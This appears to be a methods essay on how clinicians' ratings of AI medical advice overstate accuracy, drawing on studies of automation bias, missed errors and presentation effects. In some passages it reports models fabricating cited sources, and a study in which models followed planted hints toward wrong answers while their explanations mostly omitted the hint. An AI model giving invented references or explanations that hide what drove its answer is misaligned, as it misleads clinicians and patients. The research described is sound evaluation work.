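An answer had a 10% chance of being wrong before anyone rated it, and a favourable rating reduces this to 7%. That is still too high to act on the answer without checking it. The 7% is approximate because the calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and 21% of the real scores were at one end of the scale or the other. Specialists would probably do better, since their ratings of right and wrong advice were further apart. But the radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses they saw, so their approval couldn't safely replace checking an individual answer either.

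Averaging several raters' scores would remove some of the noise, but it would not help with errors that most raters miss. In the X-ray study, wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality was in a place readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. If all the raters overlook the same spot, the wrong advice will still get a high average score.

The answer keys may explain some of the weakness. A single physician finalised the correct diagnoses for the vignettes. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, three radiologists set the reference standard by majority vote. Their pairwise agreement was moderate (kappas of 0.45 to 0.50), even though the researchers had removed the cases on which the radiologists directly contradicted each other. If some of the "wrong" advice was defensible, the raters who scored it highly were not mistaken, and the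 true gap is larger than the measured one.

### Comparing tools by their average rating

A small gap per answer also makes average ratings insensitive to large differences in accuracy. If each answer gets its own rating, then:

average rating = average for right answers − (rating gap × share of answers that are wrong)

Suppose one tool is right 95% of the time and another 75% of the time. The second is wrong five times as often, a difference of 20 percentage points. With the radiologists' gap of 1.00, the tools' average ratings would differ by 0.20 points on the seven-point scale, and with the other physicians' gap of 0.40, by 0.08 points. On a five-point scale, which has four steps instead of six, these differences would shrink to about 0.13 and 0.05.

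In a survey of ten people, one physician who chooses 4 instead of 5 lowers the average by 0.1 and might not change the median, which the MATEC study reported. A survey the size of MATEC's therefore could not distinguish these two tools, even though one would be dangerous.

The formula may understate the difference, because an error that raters notice could also make them sceptical of the tool's later answers. Choudhury and colleagues found that when a participant's trust in one recommendation was a point higher, their trust in the next was about 0.27 points higher. This might only mean that some people give higher scores in general. Participants were also told after every case whether the AI had been right, and physicians who never find this out have less reason to mark a tool down.

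Raters can also perceive a difference in accuracy where there is none. Kayser and colleagues told participants that they were working with four different AI models and showed them 20 cases from each. One model actually produced all the findings, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that each version was equally accurate. The versions differed only in their explanations. One used text, another used a saliency map (a picture highlighting the parts of the X-ray that influenced the AI), a third used both and a fourth gave none. Participants judged the saliency-map version to be on average 17% less accurate than the text version.

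Their preferences would have been a poor basis for choosing a tool. On average, they ranked the text version highest and the saliency-map version lowest, but when the AI was wrong, they made the correct decision 6.2 percentage points less often with text than with saliency maps. The experiment shows that physicians can be confident but mistaken about which tool is more accurate after seeing 20 cases with each. It compared explanations on a single model, so it doesn't show that they always rank tools wrongly.

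### Satisfaction and made-up references

Most surveys an evaluator will meet ask about overall satisfaction, usually with a language model's written answers, and include no planted errors. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) studied such ratings in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital, each from a different field, brought real dilemmas from their own practice. In the first stage, each physician put five dilemmas to three models (GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, which is designed for health care) and rated the answers, knowing which model had written them. In the second stage, each physician submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to each one, three from the models and one from a human researcher, in a uniform format and without knowing which was which.

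The physicians rated each answer by responding to eight statements on a five-point scale. The median for the models' answers was 4.0 in both stages (P = 0.90), so hiding the source made no measurable difference. This does not rule out an effect of blinding, because the stages also differed in the dilemmas and in who had questioned the models, and those differences could have cancelled it out. The researchers estimated that the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about a quarter to half a point, depending on how much the scores varied.

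The researchers looked up every source that the answers cited and recorded whether it existed and whether it was relevant to the case. Across the three models, 22% of the cited sources did not exist. The share was 65% for GPT-o1 and zero for OpenEvidence. Yet physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence, and their satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the citations.

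Ben Shitrit and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias. It might be, but a simpler possibility is that the physicians didn't look up the references. The eight statements concerned matters such as clarity, length and time saved, and none asked about the sources. The scores were also so close to 4 that any correlation would have been hard to detect. Physicians do seem to respond to citations in other settings. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that they were less likely to resist wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation.

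Citation quality is only a proxy for accuracy. A model can give sound advice with an invented reference, or cite a real paper in support of a harmful treatment. The study did not assess whether the advice was clinically correct, so it can't show that physicians were satisfied with wrong answers. Five raters are also too few to show how physicians in general rate AI advice. The study does show that a set of answers can contain many fabricated references and still get a median rating of 4 out of 5.

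The blinded comparison with the human researchers' answers is slightly more encouraging. All of the humans' references were real, and a larger share were relevant. The overall scores for human and model answers were similar (P = 0.10), but physicians rated the human answers higher for reliability (P = 0.042), new information (P = 0.034) and clarity (P = 0.010). With eight statements tested and no correction for the number of tests, one or two of these differences could be due to chance. Still, an evaluator who wants ratings to reflect accuracy should ask about reliability separately, because questions about length and writing style can dilute any differences the raters noticed. Someone should also check that the references exist before physicians rate the answer, since that is a matter of fact.

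## Allow for how often clinicians accept wrong advice

Physicians can't mark down an error they haven't noticed. To judge how far a set of ratings might overstate a tool's accuracy, an evaluator needs a rough idea of what share of errors clinicians usually let through. In the studies described here, most of which recorded decisions instead of ratings, that share was roughly 40% to 80%.

### Electrocardiograms, prescriptions and mammograms

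Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines print their own interpretation of the heart tracing, so doctors were getting wrong computer advice long before language models. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 doctors in specialist training heard a short case and read the same ECG. Some copies included a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the others had no computer reading.

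The false reading made no detectable difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG (P = 0.62). However, 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Wrong advice can therefore change what doctors recommend without detectably changing how they interpret an ECG, and a researcher who had asked only for interpretations would have concluded that the false reading was harmless. The experiment used a single ECG, so the 20-point difference may not apply to others.

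The same problem occurs in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed up 988 primary care patients in Sweden in whom ECG software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong for 89 of them. Physicians didn't correct the error in 36 of those 89 cases (40%), and 12 patients were given blood thinners they didn't need. The researchers worked from patient records, so they couldn't tell whether a physician had checked the ECG and agreed with the software or had never looked at it.

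The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is especially informative because it included scenarios with no decision support. The students prescribed the unsafe drug in:

- 49% of scenarios without alerts
- 8% of scenarios where an alert correctly flagged it
- 78% of scenarios where the software failed to flag it.

They also withheld a safe drug in 64% of the scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7% of those without alerts.

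The software's failure to flag the unsafe drug therefore added 29 percentage points to an error rate that was already high. Researchers studying automation bias would focus on that increase, but the 78% matters more to someone relying on ratings, because a missed error inflates a tool's score whether or not the software caused the rater to miss it.

The 78% may be somewhat high for missing alerts alone. Whenever the software failed to flag the unsafe drug, it also gave a false alert about another drug, and some students may have assumed that the flagged drug was the problem and stopped looking.

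In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

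| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Right suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so these drops are larger than the harm wrong advice does compared with no advice. In the prescribing experiment, the same comparison gives a difference of 70 points (78% against 8%), of which only 29 were harm. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and nothing depended on the readings. The radiology experiment is good evidence that experienced specialists can be misled, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a screening clinic.

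Clinicians may also miss more abnormalities when a tool fails to flag them. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and its cases deliberately included an unusually high share of AI errors.

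### Physicians using language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, so results from ECG readings and pop-up alerts might not carry over. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial included 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

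Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the planned marking scheme, which gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and sensible next steps. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group given recommendations with planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

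That average understates the effect of wrong advice, since half of the cases had no planted errors. Scores for the physicians' top diagnosis averaged 90.5% in the group with error-free recommendations and 76.1% in the other group. If both groups scored 90.5% on the three cases without errors, a rough estimate is that the second group scored about 62% on the three cases where the advice was wrong.

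The physicians may have spotted the errors less often than the 62% suggests. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of those who avoided a wrong diagnosis may never have read the wrong advice. The trial also can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, everyone had received it.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way of warning physicians about wrong advice. They gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average verdict of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations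 (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such warnings can apparently help physicians do better with wrong advice, but in a rating study the scores would then partly reflect the other models' opinions.

Biro and colleagues studied a more routine task in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four:

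- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. For each draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited.

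The last two figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without correcting its errors. If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most 9 of them sent the draft untouched, at least 4 edited the draft and left the error in. An evaluator who assumed that edited drafts had been properly checked would have been wrong about those physicians.

Outright acceptance seems less common in daily use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. This is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show that the edits removed the errors.

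*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, provides further evidence from practice. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, but it did little better than chance. Physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison covered all consultations, so it is weak evidence of what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

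### Dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Küper and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence against widespread over-reliance. This is the experiment in which dermatologists rarely switched to the AI's answer, even when it was right. The 223 participants had 15 years of experience on average. For each of 24 skin lesions, they placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", saw the AI's answer, and could then move the slider. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate but not which five of its answers were wrong.

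Their final answers were right 65% of the time, only about one percentage point more than their first answers. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 lesions, or 79%, so on average they would have done better by always copying its answers.

The table shows what happened in the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong. These published counts are less encouraging about clinicians as raters than their apparent resistance to wrong advice would suggest.

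| First answer | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |

After seeing wrong AI advice, dermatologists gave a wrong final answer in 625 of the 1,115 cases (56%), mostly because their first answer had also been wrong. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one only 82 times. A dermatologist who has already mistaken a melanoma for a harmless mole has no reason to give the AI a low rating for making the same mistake.

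The 56% somewhat overstates how often dermatologists agreed with the wrong advice, because the researchers also counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong, and the participants who gave them may have been undecided. Even so, a low rate of switching doesn't mean that clinicians notice most errors. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were wrong on 49% of these cases, the same rate as the students prescribing without alerts. The wrong advice then raised the dermatologists' error rate by 7 points and the students' by 29.

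### Why the results differ

Results in this field are typically mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes 57 studies that measured trust. Of these, 10 described over-reliance or related biases, and others found that clinicians trusted AI too little or dismissed its alerts. The table lists the share of errors that clinicians failed to catch in the main studies above. Its last column shows how often clinicians made the same kind of error without advice, where researchers measured this.

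| Study | Clinicians | Errors that got through | Without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish ECG study | Primary care physicians | 40% | Not measured |
| Lyell and colleagues | Medical students | 78% | 49% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | Not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 55% | Not measured |
| Qazi and colleagues | Physicians with AI training | About 40% (estimated above) | Not measured |
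| Biro and colleagues | Primary care physicians | 67% | Not measured |
| Küper and colleagues | Dermatologists | 56% | 49% |

The rows measure slightly different things. For radiologists and dermatologists, for example, the figure is the share of final answers that were wrong, which may include wrong answers that differed from the AI's. The studies also differ in several ways, so no single comparison can isolate a cause, though some explanations fit better than others.

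**Expertise** has the most consistent support. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their junior colleagues, and dermatologists with more years in practice relied slightly less on the AI. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI help improved accuracy least for dermatologists and most for non-dermatologists. Clinicians who gain most from right advice probably also lose most from wrong advice, since both require them to follow it. Choudhury and colleagues, whose participants were mostly nurses, suggest that Küper and colleagues' dermatologists may have followed wrong advice less often because they were specialists. Still, even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

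When clinicians see the AI's answer may also matter. The dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study started from a finished draft and had to find a reason to change it. This could explain why so few dermatologists switched, but committing first doesn't help when the clinician and the AI make the same error.

Time pressure seems to matter less than expected. Lyell and colleagues gave students some scenarios with 6 pieces of information and others with 17, and interrupted them during some of the simpler ones. When the software failed to flag the unsafe drug, students missed it in 79% of the simple scenarios, 79% of the interrupted ones and 75% of the complex ones. Qazi and colleagues allowed more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong advice still led to errors. However, the review by Goddard and colleagues lists time pressure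 among the causes of automation bias, and none of these experiments reproduced the conditions of a night shift. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that an unhurried session will solve the problem.

Sánchez tentatively suggests that AI has helped more with detection tasks than with open-ended diagnosis because detections are easier to check. An endoscopist can check a flagged polyp by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This sounds right, and it would make the long care plans of a multi-agent tool especially hard to rate. However, an easy check only helps if people make it. The students had a drug reference in the prescribing system and instructions to use it, and most of Biro and colleagues' physicians let a misspelled drug name through.

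**How often the tool is wrong** could also affect how closely people check its advice. Biro and colleagues suggest that their participants' vigilance fell because most of the drafts were fine. Yet 22% of those drafts had errors, as did half of Qazi and colleagues' altered recommendations. If vigilance falls as a tool gets more reliable, clinicians would miss a larger share of the errors from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. The Swedish figures don't support this, since physicians corrected 60% of the false diagnoses from software that was right 91% of the time. But those physicians were treating real patients and checking a diagnosis that can often be confirmed from the tracing.

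If a rating study has no data on how often its own raters miss errors, it seems reasonable to assume they miss about half, and to check whether the conclusion would still hold if they missed 40% or 80%. Generalists judging specialist advice probably miss closer to 80%.

### From missed errors to inflated ratings

In Biro and colleagues' study, the same physicians handled the errors and gave their opinions of the tool. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Only one physician had corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a patient a faulty message in the simulation.

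Those opinions make sense given what the physicians had probably noticed. The average participant corrected only one or two of the four faulty drafts. If that person saw nothing else wrong, about 93% of the drafts would have seemed correct, while only 14 of the 18 (78%) were free of the planted errors. The missed errors would then have added about 15 percentage points to the tool's perceived accuracy, even if no one answered the questionnaire generously or carelessly.

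This explanation isn't proved. Some physicians may have noticed an error and left it because no real patient was waiting, and someone who caught all four errors might still call the drafts accurate because 78% of them were correct. Checking whether physicians who caught more errors gave lower ratings would test the explanation directly, but it would require far more than 20 participants.

Acceptance rates are not a reliable way to estimate how inflated the ratings are, because the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept can differ a great deal from the share they rate as correct. Suppose physicians see 100 wrong recommendations. They notice nothing wrong with 50 and rate those as accurate, but they doubt the other 50 and rate them as inaccurate. They have rated half of the wrong advice as accurate, but the share they accept could be very different.

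- On a busy ward, they follow all 50 that they believe, and also 20 of those they doubt, because they have no time to find an alternative. They accept 70%.
- In an experiment where they have already written down their own plan, they keep it in 30 of the 50 cases where the advice also seems fine, and they follow none of the advice they doubt. They accept 20%.

The ratings are equally inflated both times, with half of the wrong advice rated as accurate, but the acceptance rates are 70% and 20%.

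Real clinicians may follow advice they rate poorly or disregard advice they rate well. Choudhury and colleagues' participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of them. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists seldom moved towards the AI's answer, whatever they thought of it, and differences in how much they trusted the system explained only about 6% of the variation in how much they relied on it. In the ECG experiment, the false reading changed the residents' treatment decisions without detectably changing how they read the tracing.

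Asking raters how confident they are probably won't identify the errors they missed. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single wrong computer proposal made ECG readers substantially less accurate, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

When the only data are about decisions, the most useful figure is how often clinicians' final answers agreed with the wrong advice, including cases where they had made the same mistake on their own. For the dermatologists, that figure could be as high as 56%. They abandoned a right answer in only 82 cases, or 7% of those with wrong advice, and an evaluator who used the 7% would conclude that they were almost immune to the AI's errors. Final agreement is still an imperfect guide to ratings, because it includes clinicians who followed advice they doubted and would have rated low.

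## Look for what raises a rating besides correctness

Physicians can judge the same advice differently depending on how a tool presents it. If citations or explanations make wrong answers easier to accept, ratings will go up while accuracy stays the same. There is good evidence from clinicians for some of these effects, but others are guesses based on how laypeople or language models behave.

In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave three doctors about 500 descriptions of patients' complaints, each with a diagnosis from the patient's medical record, and asked whether the diagnosis was a valid hypothesis. The doctors first saw each diagnosis with an explanation by the language model GPT-3.5, and later judged nearly all the diagnoses again without it. In total, they accepted a diagnosis only with the explanation 125 times and only without it 35 times.

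The researchers gave the model only the patients' complaints and the diagnosis, and asked it to explain why the two fitted, so it would have produced a case for a wrong diagnosis just as readily. Some of the extra agreement may still have been justified, because an explanation can remind a doctor of a real link between a symptom and a disease. The doctors also always judged the diagnoses with explanations first, and they may have become stricter by the time they judged them without explanations. But when they judged 131 diagnoses again more than a month later, with new explanations, they repeated their verdict on 93% to 98% of them. Random changes of mind would also not favour one direction so strongly.

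### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

CORA is a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook before it answers, then displays the passages it used. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published in August 2026, its developers tested it with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions (736 decisions in total). For each question, the physicians:

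1. chose an answer without help
2. saw CORA's answer and its citations, and judged whether each cited passage supported that answer
3. kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Everyone saw both the answer and the citations, so the study can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the advice or the benefit of thinking about a question twice.

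The researchers used two measures that count only the cases where following or rejecting the advice could change the result:

relative AI reliance = times physicians adopted CORA's correct answer / times their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right

relative self-reliance = times physicians kept their correct answer / times their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong

Ideally, both rates would be 100%. A physician who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The physicians scored 64.3% (110 of 171) and 64.6% (31 of 48). The researchers concluded that reliance was discriminating overall, though not well calibrated. The rates differed depending on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

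| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 143 of the 154 (92.9%) where a majority judged at least one citation supportive, compared with 25 of the other 38 (65.8%). An evaluator who treated apparent support as proof of correctness would still have accepted 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers.

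The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% interval for the 8 of 23 runs from 17% to 53%, so the drop in resistance could be much smaller or larger than it looks. Its cause is also unclear, because the researchers did not randomise how supportive the citations were, and physicians judged them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found a wrong answer convincing might have switched for that reason and also read the citation generously, so the citation's apparent support may not have caused the switch.

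### Do the sources have to be relevant?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, randomised the citations in a chatbot's answers, but their 303 participants were members of the public. Participants asked their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no links, one link or five. Some participants saw relevant links, and others saw links taken at random from other people's questions.

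Links increased participants' trust in the chatbot's answers even when the links were random, though relevant links increased it more. Five links didn't increase trust more than one did. Participants checked the links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. The software added the links after the chatbot had written its answer, so they can't have made the answer more accurate.

Irrelevant citations might also raise physicians' ratings, but this is a conjecture. Physicians can often recognise an irrelevant source from its title, and they have more reason to check. However, *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) found something similar with information about a model's quality. Physicians reported that the model seemed more reliable after they had viewed this information, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about.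 The presence of the information may have reassured them more than its content did.

Comparisons between finished products can't show whether a higher rating comes from better advice or from the way it is presented. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), thirty urologists assessed UroBot, a chatbot that displays references and previews of the source text, against ChatGPT on ten cancer cases. They judged UroBot's recommendations correct 73% of the time and ChatGPT's 50%. UroBot searches the urology literature before answering, so it may well give better advice. But the urologists could also see the references, and some of the 23-point difference could come from the display.

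### Explanations

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to let clinicians review the reasoning behind its advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this works in a 2023 experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, participants diagnosed the cause of patients' respiratory failure, first alone and then with an AI model. Half of them also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

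For some cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias.

The biased models reduced diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73% by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heatmaps may have helped a little, but they clearly did not restore accuracy to the baseline.

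Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnoses, so their experiment doesn't show how the heatmaps would have affected ratings. Two studies covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* suggest that clinicians can like such explanations without benefiting much from them. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated heatmap explanations highly for trust and ease of understanding. In a separate experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a visual explanation raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

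Low ratings can be just as misleading. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with seeing none. Adding an explanation made little difference (the shift was 85 ml per hour).

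Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained advice. A developer who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the doctors were ignoring the system. Nagendran and colleagues question whether self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations. There are no agreed correct doses for sepsis, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors who followed the AI were right to.

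A language model's explanation may also leave out what determined its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint naming a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third did so about half the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often. Even so, a physician who gives a high rating to reasoning that looks sound may be rating an argument the model produced for an answer it reached some other way.

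### Format, length and fluency

Written explanations can sometimes help clinicians reject wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column of the table covers cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. For the list format, it counts agreement with the first diagnosis listed.

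| Format | Average length | Gain in accuracy over no help | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 5.0 points | 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 209 words | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 12.2 points | 30% |

Despite these differences, the three groups rated the advice about equally helpful. A developer choosing a format by its ratings would have had no reason to avoid the list, even though radiologists who saw it gave the model's wrong diagnosis far more often.

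The comparison is imperfect because the model made different mistakes in each format. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the short answer and four with step-by-step reasoning. The seven may have included cases where radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided. Spitzer and colleagues suggest another reason, that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages physicians from considering others. If so, tools that gather possible diagnoses from several agents could have the same problem, but this experiment didn't test any.

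Length alone can't explain the result, since the list and the step-by-step reasoning were similarly long. Written reasoning may not always protect clinicians, either. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants preferred text explanations to heatmaps but made worse decisions with text when the AI was wrong. Perhaps reasoning helps when a specialist can check its steps against the image but misleads when it only restates the conclusion persuasively, though neither experiment tested this.

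Fluency is harder to study because well-written answers are often better in other ways too. A direct test would give clinicians the same medical content in polished and clumsy prose, but none of the experiments described here did that. The closest evidence comes from another part of the study by Afolabi and colleagues, in which five physicians and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 patient questions. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well, while the physicians rated them differently on accuracy, completeness and potential harm. For one model, the answers that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

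This suggests that physicians aren't simply rating readability. But the researchers had no answer key for the patient questions, so they couldn't check whether the physicians' distinctions were correct. It is plausible that fluent prose inflates physicians' ratings, but this is still a conjecture.

### Agents that agree, and visible workings

A statement that several agents agree, like the one in MATEC's summary, can look like several independent opinions even if all the agents run on the same language model and share its blind spots. Testing whether the statement raises ratings would require showing clinicians the same answer with and without it. None of the studies discussed here did this, so the effect is also a conjecture.

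The closest test, by Nagendran and colleagues, used people in place of agents. In one part of the experiment, doctors saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed for the same patient. This had no statistically significant effect on the doses they chose, whereas seeing the AI's suggestion did. The result is mildly reassuring, but seeing a range of colleagues' doses is very different from being told that a panel agrees.

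The audit by Zhu, Gu and colleagues found that agents can agree on a wrong answer. But quick agreement isn't necessarily a warning sign. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had AI specialists discuss published cases and write joint reports, and the model with the best reports also reached consensus in the fewest rounds.

Many newer AI systems also display their searches and calculations. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared two versions of a language model, one that used tools and displayed each step and one with its tools switched off. Across 315 cases, they preferred the reasoning of the version with tools 84% of the time.

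This effect can't be attributed to the visible workings alone, because switching off the tools also changed the advice. In one example, the model without tools recommended adenosine for a patient with a fast heart rhythm and poorly controlled asthma. The version with tools looked up the guideline, found that adenosine was unsafe for someone with asthma, and recommended verapamil, the correct answer, so a physician who preferred that version was responding to better advice. Isolating the effect of the display would have required a third version that used the tools but hid the steps.

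Yan and colleagues also report some over-reliance, which they define as ranking a wrong answer first among three models' answers. But the physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, even if all three were wrong, so this definition counts some choices of the least bad answer as over-reliance.

Clinicians can also be right to trust a tool more because it shows its workings. In *EndoGov* (2026), a multi-agent tool for assessing risk in endometrial cancer, a rule from the guidelines can override the agents' conclusion. Three clinicians rated their trust in this mechanism 5 out of 5, explaining that the display gave the rule's number and the clause it came from. This is a good reason for trust if someone has checked that the tool applies the right rule to the right patient, but the rating doesn't show whether it does.

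### Politeness

Physicians may inflate their ratings to be kind to the colleague who built the tool. This is reasonable to suspect, particularly when the raters know the developers personally, but none of the experiments above measured it. In the sepsis experiment, doctors gave about 2 out of 5 to explanations for a system that the researchers' own group had developed, so politeness evidently doesn't guarantee a good score.

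An evaluator could test whether courtesy raises ratings by randomly choosing half of the raters to return anonymous forms to someone with no connection to the tool. If their scores are clearly lower, courtesy is probably inflating the other half's scores. With ten raters, though, the test could detect only a very large difference.

### Vary the presentation and the correctness separately

In the most informative test, the evaluator takes recommendations that they already know to be right or wrong and prepares two versions of each, one plain and one with the feature under test, such as a citation or a statement that all the agents agreed. The medical content should be the same word for word. Each physician sees each case once, in a randomly chosen version, because someone who saw both could easily guess the study's purpose.

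In an invented example, physicians give these average ratings on a five-point scale:

| | Plain | With a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Wrong advice | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Rating gap | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the tool is right 80% of the time, adding citations raises its average rating from 4.04 to 4.34 without making any more of its answers correct. The narrower gap between the ratings of right and wrong advice is the more serious problem, because it makes the ratings less useful for identifying wrong advice. If citations had raised both rows by 0.3, the average would still be inflated, but physicians would distinguish right from wrong advice as well as before. A citation that lowered the rating of wrong advice would be useful, even if the tool's average rating fell.

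Detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many ratings as detecting a change of the same size in the average, if the four cells have equal numbers of ratings. A small team should therefore test only one feature, preferably the one it most suspects.

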